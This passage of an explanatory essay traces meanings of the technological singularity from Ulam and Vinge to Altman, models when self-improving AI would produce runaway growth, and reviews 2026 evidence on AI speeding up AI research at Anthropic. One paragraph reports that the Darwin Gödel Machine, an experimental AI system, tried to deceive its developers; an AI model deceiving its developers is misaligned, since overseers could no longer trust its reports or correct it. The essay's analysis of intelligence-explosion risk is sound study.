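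Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would sacrifice beneficial AI and impose costs on industry. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that governments could change the thresholds. They add that a limit that looks very low now would permit more capable models as algorithms and training data improve. But the agreement would also restrict the research that produces better algorithms, which weakens this last reply.

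The objection shows that the agreement would require large sacrifices, but not that its limits are in the wrong place. Speed limits also apply to many drivers who would never have crashed. How much sacrifice is reasonable depends partly on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, but someone who put the chance at one in a million would have little reason to give up new medicines for such a wide safety margin.

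The right limit also depends on how much warning people would get. If dangerous abilities appear gradually and testers reliably find them, governments could set a much higher limit and tighten it when necessary. If the last stages take only a few months, a higher limit could leave too little time to act.

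## What the technological singularity means

"Technological singularity" has several meanings, and the fear that the last stages before superintelligence might take only months belongs to one of them. Vinge took the word from an older text in which it meant something else, and later writers changed its meaning again. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) nevertheless says that the term has "a precise meaning", which Vinge gave it in 1993.

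### From a conversation to a dated forecast

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, who helped found game theory and the theory of computing. They had discussed how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, which seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Writers often credit the phrase to von Neumann, but Ulam was paraphrasing, so the word "singularity" may be his.

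In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Near an "essential" singularity, a function approaches neither a finite value nor infinity. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, it suggests a future that nobody can extrapolate, more than one of infinite growth. On the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. That method cannot give a function a value at an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, and he may have meant "essential singularity" only as a figure of speech.

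Vinge considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity", whereas he thought von Neumann had been talking about "normal progress". Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. That intelligence could be an AI program, a large computer network together with its users, a person closely linked to a computer, or a person with a biologically improved brain. Vinge thought improving human minds was probably an easier route than building AI.

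Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Enthusiasts had been predicting AI within thirty years for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has about four years left. His abstract makes a bolder prediction, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end "shortly after". In 2023 there were chatbots, but no AI was superhuman in general.

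Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work, and machines would become very powerful but never "wake up". He thought this would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress. So an AI boom that made everyone rich would not be a singularity in his sense unless it also produced minds more intelligent than people.

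The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his predictions that AI would match people at every human ability by 2029, and that by 2045 people would merge with machines and so multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold". Vinge used the word for a point at which the old rules stop working, while Kurzweil used it for a period whose course he thought he could predict.

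### Accelerating change, event horizon, intelligence explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were conflating different ideas of the Singularity. He separated these ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a much bolder strong claim. He did not specify what would show that each school's claims had come true, or whether they require superintelligence first, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from his descriptions.

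| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim | What would count as its having happened | Superintelligence needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Inventions arrive when the curve predicts; no single event | No |
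| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than people will make the future different in kind | That future is absolutely unpredictable to anyone less intelligent | Such minds exist, and kinds of forecast that used to work fail | Smarter-than-human minds, but not necessarily far smarter |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one more of similar size, up to physical limits | AI's own work makes AI improve faster and faster | No; superintelligence is the result |

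It is hard to say when accelerating change would amount to a singularity, because a smooth exponential curve has no special point. If a quantity doubles every d years, its value after t years is:

x(t) = x(0) × 2^(t/d)

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles over every period of a certain fixed length, whenever that period starts. The point where growth appears to "take off" on a chart depends on the chart's scale. A singularity defined by this kind of growth is therefore a chosen threshold, such as Kurzweil's billionfold increase in effective intelligence. That increase takes about 30 doublings, or one roughly every six and a half months if they all happen between 2029 and 2045. Nobody could check whether they had happened, because "effective intelligence" has no agreed unit.

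In the event-horizon school's view, a singularity requires both a smarter-than-human mind and a future that can no longer be forecast, but either could occur without the other. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything, which Chalmers calls AI+, might appear in a world that stayed fairly predictable. A war or a pandemic might also make forecasts fail without any new kind of mind.

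An intelligence explosion can start before AI reaches superintelligence. Yudkowsky's core claim begins with minds "smarter than the smartest existing humans", but Chalmers noted that a system below human level overall might be enough. Yudkowsky compares his strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes more than one other to split. Whether AI research could behave this way depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

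Yudkowsky thought a theory of the singularity should do more than define it. An older document by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He asked why that moment was interesting, since nothing followed from the definition. He also disliked a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", his term for the vague belief that some enormous event is coming, held without any of the arguments for it.

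### Why the strong claims conflict

The core claims are compatible. Technology that accelerates its own progress could produce smarter minds, which could speed up technology and make the future very strange. The strong claims contradict each other, and Yudkowsky's example of a contradiction is a forecast for 2099.

A forecaster might assume that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and extend that trend from 2030 to 2099. That is 34.5 doublings in 69 years, so chips in 2099 would have about 24 billion times as many transistors as chips in 2030. Someone who accepts the strong event-horizon claim has to reject this forecast if smarter-than-human minds appear before 2099, because those minds might stop making chips or use something that no human has thought of.

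A believer in the strong intelligence explosion would reject the same forecast as too slow, because the two-year doubling reflects how fast human engineers work. Minds that thought a thousand times faster could do 69 years of thinking in about 25 days. Factories and experiments would add delays, but there is no reason to expect the two-year doubling to continue.

The strong versions of the event horizon and the intelligence explosion are also inconsistent with each other. The intelligence explosion is a forecast that smarter-than-human minds will build even smarter ones, at roughly the speed of electronics, until they reach physical limits. If their behaviour is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that they will do this. They might all refuse, like the machine in Good's science fiction story.

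Vinge mostly avoids these contradictions because he uses a hardware trend to predict only when superhuman minds will arrive, which is when the future becomes unpredictable. The contradictions are a bigger problem for Kurzweil. He expects machines to match people in 2029 and then extends his forecast to 2045, though machines would presumably surpass the people making the forecast during those years. He can keep the 2045 date only by denying that smarter minds would make the future unpredictable or change the speed of progress.

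### How unpredictable the future would be

The argument for the strong event-horizon claim, as Yudkowsky summarizes it, is that knowing where Deep Blue would move in a chess game requires playing at Deep Blue's level, so knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent.

The premise is roughly true of individual moves in difficult positions, but the conclusion is too broad because a player can often predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. The usual formula for chess ratings shows how. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is:

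Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.91, and a lead of 800 points raises it to 0.99. As a program improves, a human opponent finds its moves harder to foresee and its victory easier to foresee. (Deep Blue itself was not far enough ahead for this. It lost its first match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the second by only 3½ to 2½.)

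Predicting that a chess program will win is easy partly because everyone knows its goal is to win. If a brilliant player might have taken a bribe to lose, spectators who admired her skill would still not know whom to bet on. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict a good deal about where it would steer events, even if they could not predict how. Without that knowledge, they might be able to predict very little, and greater intelligence would help them only if it helped them discover those goals. The chess analogy therefore supports a narrower claim, that people could not foresee a superintelligence's methods.

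The limit also depends on who is predicting. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict a chess program's move by running an exact copy of the program first. Developers could do something similar with a copy of an AI system, provided the copy received the same inputs. This requires access and computing power, not equal intelligence. People who could consult one superintelligence about another might also predict more than people relying on their own judgment.

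Some events would stay predictable even if a superintelligence existed. Astronomers have calculated that a total solar eclipse will cross North America on 14 September 2099. A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, and would be very unlikely to change the Moon's orbit to prevent the eclipse. "Absolutely unpredictable" is therefore too strong, even for the year Yudkowsky uses as his example. Politics, fashion and the choice of new inventions are much more likely to become unpredictable, because they depend on what the most capable minds decide to do.

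Those subjects were never very predictable, though. Ulam remembers most of von Neumann's political forecasts before the Second World War, and his military forecasts during it, as "amazingly correct". But after the war, von Neumann wrongly considered another calamity extremely likely almost at once. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. People also disagree about how well past forecasters did. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, but some independent estimates are much lower. Such percentages also depend heavily on how many easy predictions a forecaster includes.

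A fair test would compare forecasting before and after the supposed singularity. For example, researchers could measure how many years ahead experts can forecast better than someone who assumes that present trends will continue. If that period fell from ten years to one, the future would have become much harder to predict. But this would be a matter of degree, and it could happen gradually, without a point at which prediction suddenly became impossible.

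Vinge claimed that prediction beyond the singularity would become very unreliable, which is more defensible than saying that it would be impossible. He wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations showed something unknowable arriving soon. But he still guessed at what was behind the wall, though he said he had only analogies to go on. He thought human extinction was possible, and that human-level machines would survive as parts of larger minds, some of them doing nothing but processing signals.

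### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's essay of June 2025 uses "singularity" for a gradual process with no single decisive moment. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes him as writing that humanity had already passed the "event horizon", that "the takeoff has started" and that people were close to building digital superintelligence. He described two loops. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the money that people expect AI to earn pays for data centres, which make more powerful AI possible.

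Altman's evidence was more modest than his language. It included scientists' reports of being two or three times more productive, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam quotes him describing the process as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning an early form of AI that improves AI. Altman added that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code completely autonomously.

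The essay uses language from all three schools but makes none of their strong claims. "Takeoff" comes from discussions of the intelligence explosion, but Altman's loops still involve people. The two loops resemble accelerating change, in which advances in technology speed up further advances. "Event horizon" is Yudkowsky's name for the limit of prediction, but Altman wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit", which is inconsistent with Vinge's opaque wall.

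The main criticism of Altman's essay is that it keeps the name "singularity" but drops what made the idea distinctive. Vinge's singularity was a break, possibly "in the blink of an eye" and beyond any hope of control. If a singularity can also be slow, predictable and manageable, the term might also cover electrification. Altman's version also does poorly on Yudkowsky's requirement that a theory have consequences, because the essay's predictions would be just as interesting without the word. The criticism is weaker if Altman is compared with Kurzweil, who had already departed from Vinge's meaning by describing the singularity as a period on a smooth curve.

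In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Marcus objects that none of the executives who claim the singularity has arrived "has actually defined what they mean". None of the meanings he considers fits. People do not live in an age of abundance, some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again, and humans can still switch the systems off. Like Altman, Marcus doubts that our descendants will look back on a single magic moment, but the two disagree about whether the process has begun, and Marcus does not expect any such moment this decade.

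Other critics object to the word "gentle". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) takes the essay's central thesis to be that AI is all upside. Vinge, by contrast, thought the period after the singularity could be "pretty bad". Kahn (2025) accepts that Altman may be right about the event horizon but thinks it is unclear whether what follows will be gentle. He cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental AI system that tried to deceive its developers. The developers detected the problem easily but said preventing it would take more work. Maginative suggests that the gentleness might be the most dangerous part. That is plausible, because a slow change, unlike a sudden shock, would give governments no clear signal of when to act.

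In their 2026 Atlantic article "The Singularity Is Not What It Seems", Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel emphasize human responsibility for the incentives, competition and weak safeguards behind the AI race. If people created these conditions, they could presumably change them, and a process that people can still redirect is not yet a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

### Whether people could miss it

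The best defence of Altman's usage is that people inside a great change may not notice a break. His metaphor of a black hole's event horizon supports this, because a traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would feel nothing special at the horizon. But the horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can return, so the traveller could no longer avoid the singularity further in. *Is This the Singularity?* describes that singularity as the place where the equations stop making sense, "the physical equivalent of dividing by zero". Taken literally, Altman's metaphor means that nobody can turn back, but it leaves open how gentle the rest of the change will be.

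The comparison shows that "life feels normal" is a poor argument against Altman. It is not an argument for him either, because life also feels normal to someone who is nowhere near a black hole. Physicists do not rely on feelings to find a horizon. They calculate the radius r of a simple, non-rotating black hole from its mass M:

r = 2GM / c²

In the formula for the radius of a black hole's event horizon, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a horizon about three kilometres from its centre. AI has no corresponding formula, and Altman did not name a measurable quantity that would mark the point of no return. If Marcus is right that people can still switch the systems off, humanity has not passed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to use the metaphor loosely in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He called his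 October lecture to the International Monetary Fund "Inside the Event Horizon" and spent much of it on how humanity could share AI's benefits through foresight and restraint, although restraint would not help a traveller inside a real event horizon.

Exponential growth, which a defender might appeal to instead of the black hole comparison, does not single out any period as the singularity. If a technology becomes twice as powerful every year, it will be 1,024 times as powerful in ten years, and ten years ago it had 1/1,024 of its present power. Growth looks steep ahead and flat behind, and it would have looked the same in any earlier year. People would never notice a break because the curve has none. If steady acceleration is enough, people were already living in the singularity in 1500, because in Yudkowsky's account of accelerating change, technology advanced faster 500 years ago than 5,000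 years ago, and it advances faster still today.

More recent definitions have a similar problem. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders use the term to mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. But for many decades no doctor has been able to read all the new medical research, so in one sense people fell behind long ago. The definition is useful only if it specifies who has to keep up and with what. For example, it could specify that a power grid's engineers can no longer understand changes to its software before those changes take effect.

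The Industrial Revolution is a better precedent for Altman's gentle singularity than either the black hole or the exponential curve. Many people who lived through it could not have said when it began, but it was a real break. Income per person in Britain had grown very slowly for centuries and then began a sustained rise, which economic historians can find in the records of wages, prices and output. A gentle singularity could be real in the same way, but the evidence for it would be a lasting change in the rate of growth, not growth alone. On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential progress is a straight line, and a change in its rate is a bend. It may take several years of data to tell a bend from a few good years, so Altman's claim that the takeoff had started in 2025 was, at best, early.

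## When self-improving AI would produce runaway growth

An intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps getting faster because of its own results. A lasting rise in the growth rate, like that of the Industrial Revolution, would be a break in history but would not meet this condition. I. J. Good thought an explosion would certainly happen once a machine was intelligent enough. Later writers have worked out the conditions under which he would be right, and in 2026 researchers tried to measure whether AI companies were close to meeting them.

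### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's argument has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

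Good expected such a machine too early, but a later one could still start the same process, so most of the debate is about the steps that follow. Critics can also doubt that anyone will ever build one.

The second step is true, but improving an AI system also takes experiments, which need chips and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training runs used 10%. An AI system with better ideas than its makers but no more chips would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

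In the third step, the machine could design a better one, but it might not choose to. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI would have the same reason for caution that people have. Nobody can reliably make a more capable system share its creator's goals, so an AI that built one might be creating a rival. This is a good objection to assuming that every capable AI would try to improve itself. It is weaker where people direct the work, because they are building more capable systems despite the same risk, and an AI with no strong goals of its own might do as they asked.

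The fourth step is the weakest, because an endless series of improvements can add up to little. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but even after infinitely many generations the total gain is only about 21%. Cunningham and colleagues likewise criticize Good's word "unquestionably", because the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

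In a more careful version of the argument, Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, each within a limited time and "absent defeaters". Defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate prevention. Someone who expects governments to ban the research can therefore accept every premise and still not expect superintelligence.

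Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ requires a method of creating AI that people can extend. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it doesn't teach parents how to create anything more intelligent. Training a neural network seems extendible, since developers can use more data, more chips or a better algorithm. An objector would have to show that the gains from these changes stop near human level, and superhuman results in mathematics suggest that they don't, at least in that field.

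To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers assumes that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows without limit. If each gain is only half the previous one, the total gain levels off at the 21% in the example above. The argument therefore depends on how much each gain in intelligence improves design ability, which has to be measured.

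### The growth condition

A simple equation shows how much depends on that rate. Let I be a machine's ability and suppose that it grows as:

dI/dt = c × I^p

Here c sets the initial pace, and p determines how strongly present ability affects further progress. The percentage growth rate is c × I^(p − 1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as ability rises, so progress continues but slows in percentage terms. If p is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity after a finite time:

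t* = 1 / (c × (p − 1))

This formula applies when I starts at 1. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic. With c = 1 per year, ability becomes infinite after 2 years if p = 1.5 and after 10 years if p = 1.1.

| p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 8,100 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
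| 1.5 | 4 | Infinite | – | – |

After one year, p = 1 and p = 1.1 are almost impossible to tell apart, because the abilities they predict differ by about 5% and no test of AI is that precise. After nine years, the ability predicted by p = 1.1 is more than a million times greater. Forecasters who fit such a curve to a short run of data can therefore get almost any long-term forecast they like.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In an example from Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ability A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A. An ability that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. A monthly growth rate that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% therefore does not prove that the curve is hyperbolic.

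The choice of scale matters less here than in Chalmers's comparison with a mouse. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, because the rating is a logarithm of those odds. Ord points out that if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too. People who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential can therefore still agree on whether it has a singularity.

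There are exceptions, and the time horizon may be one. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If the machine stopped making mistakes, that time would become infinite, while its share of correct answers would only reach 100%. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still be unable to learn from experience.

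### The speed explosion

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in speed alone. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers then take over the work. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

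2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each step takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many steps fit into four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. The shrinking steps are the only cause of this explosion, because the researchers never become cleverer and each step only doubles the speed.

Ord calls the time for one trip around such a loop the generation time, and he argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of improvements can happen by a given date, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. If engineers can never design, make and install faster chips in less than three months, for example, Solomonoff's first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but each later one takes three months. Computers then become 16 times faster every year, which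 is extremely fast but only exponential. They would be over a million times faster after 7.75 years, whereas without the minimum they would become infinitely fast after four.

Some loops take much longer than three months. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades, and developing better methods for the main stage of training a model would take months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but without changes to the model those improvements would probably run out quickly. He concludes that growth faster than exponential is much more likely than growth towards a true singularity.

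Physical limits would eventually slow growth in all of these cases, because chips can only become so efficient and the energy available on Earth is finite. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but nobody knows at what level. Runaway growth might also stop far below any physical limit if the designers ran out of useful training data or ideas for improving neural networks.

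So the important question is how far the process would run before it slowed. In the example with p = 1.5, ability passes 100 times its starting value after 1.8 years and a million times after 1.998 years. A limit at either level would end the runaway growth at almost the same time, but a hundredfold gain and a millionfold gain could lead to very different worlds.

Progress can also be dangerously fast without an explosion. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

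### Returns to research

Better software is the most likely source of runaway growth without new factories, because it lets the same chips do more work. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the research that improves AI software. Their condition for acceleration is that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

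To see why one doubling is the threshold, let r be the number of efficiency doublings that each doubling of research input produces. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the workforce grows by a factor of 2^r. But the next doubling of total research input needs twice as much work as the last. It therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long:

- If r = 0.7, each doubling of input takes 23% longer than the one before, and progress slows.
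- If r = 1, each takes the same time, and efficiency grows exponentially.
- If r = 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates.

The value of r already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, β measures how quickly this happens, and λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, given that some will duplicate each other's work. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, the exponent in the growth equation is p = 1 + λ − β. Since r is λ divided by β, p is above 1 when r is above 1.

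Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. They take both to be tripling every year, which makes r exactly 1, the borderline between slowing and accelerating. But published estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. One study puts it at tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. Another finds 2.5-fold a year at the largest training scale and 1.5-fold at small scale, which would make r about 0.8 and 0.4. The evidence is therefore compatible with an explosion but does not show that one will happen.

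Eth and Davidson read the evidence as more favorable to runaway growth and conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also consider how progress could be delayed by the months needed to train a model from scratch and by the computing power needed for experiments. Better algorithms might reduce both, but Ord observes that training time would eventually reach some minimum.

### Thorstad's objections

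In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom rely on implausible assumptions about growth. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it.

One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This shows diminishing returns, but chips would still pass Eth and Davidson's test easily. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r, the ratio of the two, was about 5. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough, and we can't infer how steep they are in AI from the general claim that ideas get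 harder to find.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for Eth and Davidson's argument. Their condition that r exceed 1 works best if AI researchers are the only input that matters. Suppose that researchers account for a third of research effort and experiments on a fixed stock of chips account for the rest. Doubling the number of researchers then raises effort by only a third of a doubling, so r would have to exceed 3. One older estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Better software would also make the experiments more efficient, so a threshold of 3 is probably too high. Nobody has measured by how much, and a study of past spending at AI companies was inconclusive.

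A bottleneck can also stop an explosion after it has begun. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it is good at until the remaining parts limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, steady gains in performance have required exponential increases in computing. The strength of this objection depends partly on how performance is measured, as the Elo example shows. An explosion in software efficiency could also happen without a proportional rise in intelligence, as long as the systems became good enough at improving software. But such an explosion would be less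 impressive, because software could become a million times more efficient without the systems that run on it becoming superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which most of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Progress might accelerate in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while abilities that are hard to grade reliably improve slowly. The loop might also help AI discover how to learn from a few examples, and the narrow gains would then spread quickly to broad abilities.

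### Nordhaus's economic tests

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus considers ways that rapid progress in computing could make the whole economy grow ever faster. He looks for signs of such a singularity in national statistics.

Growth could accelerate if computers replace workers easily. Income would then shift from wages to the owners of capital, investment per worker would rise faster and faster, and productivity growth would accelerate. Growth could also accelerate if people spend a growing share of their money on information products as these become cheaper, because the fastest-improving industry would then become most of the economy. If they spend a shrinking share instead, industries that improve slowly, such as housing and personal care, would dominate, and overall growth would stay slow. Farming, for example, became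 far more productive and shrank to a small part of rich economies.

Nordhaus turned these possibilities into tests that use published data, and most came out negative. Some indicators were moving toward their thresholds, but so slowly that they were still many decades away. His data ended before modern chatbots, but later evidence is similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

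These are good tests of whether an economic singularity has arrived, but they would give little warning of an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could run for some time before it affected national productivity, and a narrow acceleration might hardly affect productivity at all. The most relevant evidence of an intelligence explosion therefore comes from the companies.

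### How much AI research AI does

"Recursive self-improvement" usually means AI helping to build better AI, but people disagree about how much help counts. METR (2026) observes in a July note that some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement, while others require growth faster than exponential, or a system that improves itself without people. It has already happened by the loosest definition, since Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic puts into use, according to an Anthropic report covered by The Decoder. It has not happened by the strictest definition, since the same report says that no AI system yet designs its own successor autonomously.

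On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is for August, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work while people supervise. *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The 26% figure also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

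OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' failure rates on OpenAI's internal work suggest that "intern" is about right. People still set the company's research priorities, and a system that needs human direction does not complete the cycle of self-improvement in Good's argument.

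### Whether progress has accelerated

Anthropic also publishes estimates of its own speed-up from AI. In August it reported that the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible.

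Outsiders had reason to be cautious about these self-assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their work.

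METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, where it interviewed staff about 15 times and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measured progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

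The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it saw no evidence of major bottlenecks ahead.

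Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that progress could accelerate further. Despite the redactions, METR's report is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, because its writers had access to the data and were not paid by Anthropic. It also makes Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" look out of date.

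### Whether the loop sustains itself

If AI made research twice as fast and the effect then stopped growing, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from runaway growth by how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to, a measure similar to the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. Growth is runaway when this number is above 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

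Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate where AI stands relative to a threshold of this kind. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model, it would if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. The calculation combines their value of 1 for r with an estimate that each 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index:

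1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was close to zero. In a survey from spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. They conclude that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although they seemed to be strengthening. They call this a rough calculation, and assuming tenfold instead of threefold growth in efficiency would lower the threshold to about 7%.

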